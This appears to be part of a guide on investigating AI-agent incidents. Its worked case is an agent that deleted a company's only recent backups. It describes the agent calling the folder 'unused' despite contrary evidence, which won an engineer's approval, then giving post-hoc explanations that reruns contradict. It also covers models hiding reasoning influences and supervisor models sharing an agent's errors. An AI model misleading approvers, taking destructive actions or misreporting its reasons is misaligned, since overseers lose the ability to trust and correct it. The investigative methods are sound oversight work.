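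Records from a streaming service showed that one of her phones had been playing a television programme during the drive. They refuted her claim about the phones but couldn't show where she had been looking, so the board also needed the video from inside the car. In 2019 it concluded that her phone had visually distracted her, and that Uber's poor supervision of its operators had contributed to the crash. Her lawyers maintained that she had only been listening to the programme. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment.

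Transport investigators try to reduce the incentive to withhold information. Under international civil aviation rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame, and US law bars the use of the board's reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. The prosecution in Arizona shows that these protections are limited.

A company investigating a deleted backup can promise not to discipline the engineer for what he says, but it usually can't guarantee that a court will never see the interview notes. The investigator should tell him this before the interview, even if it makes him more guarded. He may want legal advice if customers have lost data.

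The investigator should also consider who benefits from each account. The engineer benefits if the agent is found to have misled him, his employer benefits if he is found to have been careless, and the agent's developer benefits if the employer is found to have given the agent too much access. A statement that harms the speaker, such as "I didn't read past the first line", is usually more credible than one that helps him. But an employee may accept blame to protect a colleague, so the investigator should still compare such statements with the records.

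### AI supervisors

If the supervisor at step 39 had been another model, its stated reasons for approving would need the same checks as the agent's, though in some ways they would be easier to check than a human's. The log would contain everything the model received, and an investigator could restart 40 copies of the model from just before the approval, add the file dates to the request in half of them, and compare how often each half approves.

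An AI supervisor may share the agent's errors, especially if both run on the same model. Suppose each accepts an outdated note 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will accept the note only 4% of the time. If they make errors in exactly the same cases, both will accept it 20% of the time, and the supervisor's check adds nothing. A developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, which is reasonable only to the extent that the agents fail in different cases.

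A supervising model also reads a lot of text written by the agent, and may come to see the task as the agent does. This often happened to the GPT-5.6 Sol analysts in the Hugging Face investigation. Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading transcripts full of agents colluding might put the idea of collusion in the analysts' minds, but they found no instance of it. They got somewhat better results by changing the analysts' instructions. In the backup case, an investigator could give some copies of the supervising model only the folder listing and the proposed command, without the agent's description of the folder. If those copies refuse far more often than the others, the description probably helped win approval.

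## Weighing the accounts together: a worked case

The investigator in the backup case now has the log, the reasoning trace, the results of her restarts, and answers from the agent and the engineer. In a presentation on how the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) analyses accidents, Walker (2006) describes evidence tables, which set out the support for a proposed finding. The investigator's version puts the accounts side by side. For the agent, it uses the answers most copies gave when she restarted them just after step 41.

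| Subject | Agent | Log and reasoning trace | Restarts | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "To free 200 GB. I looked for one folder that was big enough." | The engineer asked for 200 GB. The trace doesn't explain the choice of folder. | Not yet tested | "I meant old logs, not backups." |
| Information | "The note said the folder was no longer in use, and the listing confirmed it." | The agent read the note at step 12. The listing at step 23 shows files from the previous night. | 18 of 20 copies delete the folder with the note's sentence in place, 16 of 20 without it | "The request said 'unused', and I didn't look any further." |
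| Rejected options | "I considered archiving the folder, but it would have taken too long." | The trace doesn't mention archiving. | 4 of 40 copies archive the folder, and 5 of 40 when told that archiving takes a minute | Doesn't know |
| Confidence | "90% sure that nobody needed it." | No figure | Copies asked before the deletion average 70% | "It sounded certain." |

The agent and the engineer both said that the agent had called the folder unused and that the engineer had approved its deletion. The log shows the same and would have been enough on its own to establish it.

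The agent's claim that the listing confirmed the note contradicts the log, which is more reliable here because it contains the listing itself. The investigator should still report what the agent said. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which gives guidance to expert witnesses in England and Wales, tells experts to make clear when observations contradict one another and so weaken the overall case. Nobody appears to have published similar guidance on AI agents whose answers conflict with their records.

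Nothing can test the claim that the agent considered archiving. In reruns, copies of the agent archive the folder about as often when archiving takes only a minute as when it takes longer, so time probably wasn't the obstacle. But reruns can't show what the original agent considered.

That leaves the most important claim, which is that the agent deleted the folder because of the note.

### How much an admission is worth

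The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable an answer is if the claimed influence was real than if it was not:

likelihood ratio = P(answer, if the influence was real) / P(answer, if it was not)

Multiplying the odds before the answer by this ratio gives the odds after it.

Suppose the investigator starts with even odds that the note drove the deletion. By "drove" she means that the agent, once it had the engineer's approval, would probably not have deleted the folder without the note. She sets the chance that an agent admits a real influence at 70.9%, the disclosure rate that Hao and colleagues found for Qwen3-235B when they planted plausible reasons in its reasoning. She assumes an agent falsely admits an influence 2% of the time.

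If the agent admits that the note influenced it, the ratio is 0.709 / 0.02, or about 35. Odds of 35 to 1 correspond to a probability of about 97%. If it denies the influence, the ratio is 0.291 / 0.98, or about 0.30, and the probability falls to 23%.

The result is very different with the 5.1% disclosure rate for DeepSeek-R1 and extreme reasons, or with more false admissions.

| Disclosure rate | False-admission rate | Probability after an admission | Probability after a denial |
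|---|---|---|---|
| 70.9% | 2% | 97% | 23% |
| 70.9% | 10% | 88% | 24% |
| 5.1% | 2% | 72% | 49% |
| 5.1% | 10% | 34% | 51% |

In the last row, an admission lowers the probability that the note drove the deletion. If the note drove the deletion in 500 of 1,000 cases, the agent would admit it in about 26 of those 500, but would also admit it in 50 of the 500 cases where the note made no difference. About two out of three admissions would therefore be false. This happens because the agent hides most real influences and sometimes reports ones that didn't exist.

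Most admissions can be false even when the false-admission rate is 2%. If the note had driven the deletion in only 100 of the 1,000 cases, an agent with the 5.1% disclosure rate would make about 5 true admissions in those cases and 18 false ones in the other 900.

The Forensic Science Regulator warns of a related mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to treat the strength of the evidence as the probability that a claim is true. Forensic experts can avoid it by reporting the ratio and leaving the conclusion to the court. A company's investigator usually has to reach the conclusion too, so she should state her starting odds separately and let readers substitute their own.

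She should also avoid reporting "97%", because her figures are too rough. Under the guidance, she should give an order of magnitude when data are limited, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable". On the guidance's scale, a ratio between about 1 and 3 doesn't help to decide between two claims. The third row of the table has a ratio of only 2.6, so its 72% is weaker support than it seems.

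### The false-admission rate has to be measured

The 2% was an assumption. Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute report the closest measurements in *Did you lie?* (2026). They asked ordinary models about four behaviours, such as inventing citations, that researchers had trained into other models. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed on 7 or 8 of the 40 questions about each behaviour (17.5% to 20%), and two Qwen models did so on none or one.

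The wording of the question also affected the answers. Llama 3.3 70B answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" but no to "Do you have a secret objective?" On 11 questions about deliberate underperformance, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave six false confessions, while Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models gave none.

An assumed false-admission rate of 2% could therefore be about right for one model and ten times too low for another. If the rate is 20%, an admission raises a 50% probability to only 78% with the higher disclosure rate, and lowers it to 20% with the lower one. A small test can't confirm a rate as low as 2%. As with the restarts, finding none in 40 is consistent with a true rate as high as about 7%, and an investigator would need about 150 questions without a false admission to be confident that the rate is below 2%.

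Cooney and colleagues asked about lasting traits, whereas the investigator wants to know what caused one action. The disclosure rates also come from a different setting, since Hao and colleagues asked about items missing from lists. They describe their rates as lower bounds because they counted only clear acknowledgments. The calculation above treats every other answer as a denial, although a model that gives a different reason hasn't denied the real one.

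Another problem in the backup case is that the investigator is comparing "the note drove the deletion" with "it didn't". The Forensic Science Regulator cautions that such a simple negation tends to maximise the ratio. A more useful alternative is that the agent chose the folder for its size and would have deleted it anyway. Such an agent might still blame the note when asked.

She can measure both rates on the agent itself. Suppose she collects 100 decisions from its other clean-up jobs, each involving a note, and uses reruns to check whether removing the note changes what the agent does. She then asks copies of the agent whether the note affected them.

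| Effect of removing the note | Decisions | Copies that blame the note |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the decision | 50 | 45 (90%) |
| Makes no difference | 50 | 30 (60%) |

For this agent, an admission has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5. It raises a probability of 50% to only 60%, so the agent's explanation for the deletion is very weak evidence. A denial would have been stronger evidence, with a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, which lowers the probability from 50% to 20%.

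A lie detector wouldn't help much. Cooney and colleagues tested four kinds on 13 models they had trained to deny a hidden behaviour. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Two existing methods, one based on activations and the other on the probabilities of answers to unrelated questions, scored 0.52 and 0.50. A new one that reads the activations when a model answers "Did you lie?" scored 0.65. A model that read the reasoning trace scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed what they believed. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs.

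Even a perfect detector could miss the error in the backup case, because an agent that wrongly blames a note may simply be mistaken.

### Witnesses who share a source

Collecting more answers makes up for weak ones only to the extent that the answers are independent. Suppose ten restarted copies all deny that the note affected them, and the investigator uses the 70.9% and 2% rates. If the answers were independent, she could multiply ten ratios of 0.30, and the probability that the note drove the deletion would fall from 50% to about 1 in 190,000. If the copies always answer alike, nine of the denials add nothing, and the probability falls only to 23%.

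Hao and colleagues' results show why she can't just multiply. Qwen3-235B's 70.9% disclosure rate is an average over 50 requests, and its rates on single requests ranged from 16% to 99%. The copies are all questioned about the same deletion, which the model may rarely admit to. If the true rate for this case were 16%, ten denials would lower the probability only to about 18%.

People and agents can share a source too. The agent's request described the folder as unused, and the engineer told a colleague the next morning that the agent had deleted "an unused folder". He got the word from the request, and the agent probably got it from the note, a sentence written fourteen months earlier. Treating their statements as independent evidence would be a mistake, which the Forensic Science Regulator calls "double-counting". The same mistake can occur when an agent and its supervisor have both read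 an automatic summary of a run.

The investigator writes down where each witness got each claim and counts claims with the same origin once. The engineer is still an independent witness to other things, such as whether he opened the folder. The investigator would learn more about whether anyone was using the folder from the backup program's schedule, or from a colleague who set the program up and hasn't read the agent's messages.

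### What happened at step 41

The reruns are better evidence about the note than anything the witnesses said, but 20 runs of each version are too few. The agent deleted the folder in 18 runs with the sentence and 16 without it, so removing the sentence could do anything from raising the deletion rate by 13 percentage points to lowering it by 33. She therefore runs 200 copies of each version from just before step 12. The agent deletes the folder in 176 runs with the sentence and 168 without it. (These counts include deletions at any later step, so the rates are higher than the 65% for step 41 alone.) The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from -3 to 11. Once the agent had approval, the note made little difference to whether it deleted the folder.

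The note may still have helped to get the engineer's approval. Her reruns could not test this, because she had answered every copy's request with the original approval. When she reads the requests, she finds that 170 of the 200 copies with the sentence called the folder unused, compared with 24 of the 200 without it. She then shows the original request to ten colleagues who haven't heard about the incident, and eight approve it. Of ten others who see the same request without the word "unused", two approve it. Finally, she restarts 40 copies from step 39 and has the engineer refuse, and none of the copies deletes the folder.

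So the note did contribute to the loss of the backups, mainly through the engineer. The agent repeated the claim in the note, he believed the agent, and the agent would not have gone ahead without him.

Another of the agent's answers is more useful, its statement that it was looking for one folder that was big enough. The investigator restarts 40 copies of the agent with the folder's real size of 240 GB and 40 with a reported size of 20 GB. In the first group, 35 copies delete the folder, compared with 6 in the second. Size clearly mattered, but this edit can't show whether the agent wanted the largest folder or any folder that would finish the job in one step.

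### Findings and hypotheses

The agent's two explanations sounded equally reasonable in the interview. The investigator treated both as hypotheses, so she could reject the one about the note and keep the other. If she had accepted the explanation about the note as a finding, the company would probably have corrected its old notes and put the agent back to work. The agent would then probably have deleted the next large folder that a busy supervisor approved.

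Forensic scientists and accident investigators make a similar distinction. The Forensic Science Regulator separates investigative opinions, which offer possible explanations, from evaluative ones, which weigh the evidence for competing claims. An investigative opinion can suggest what to test but has no value as proof. Ezell and colleagues likewise use their framework to generate hypotheses about what caused an incident involving an AI agent, and they link each one to the records needed to test it.

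ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* provides a workable rule for when to treat a hypothesis as a finding. Both the factor's existence and its influence must be "probable". A factor counts as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have occurred. The note meets the last condition, because without it the request would probably not have included the word "unused".

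According to ATSB's *About investigation reports*, the bureau's final reports normally put the evidence, the analysis and the findings in separate sections. A report on the backup case could keep the agent's statements apart from the findings in the same way:

> The agent deleted the company's only recent backups at step 41, after the engineer approved its request. The request called the folder unused, although the agent had received a listing that showed files from the previous night. An outdated note probably led the agent to use that word, and the word probably contributed to the approval. Once the agent had approval, the note had little effect on whether it deleted the folder (4 percentage points, 95% confidence interval -3 to 11), but the folder's size had a large effect. In interviews after the event, most copies of the agent said that it had deleted the folder because of the note,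 and that it had considered archiving the folder. Reruns did not support the first statement, we could not test the second, and we do not rely on either. One hypothesis for further testing is that the agent prefers one large deletion to several small ones, even when there are signs that the large folder is in use. We have tested the effect of size on only one folder, and the agent should not have permission to delete backups until we have tested it on others.
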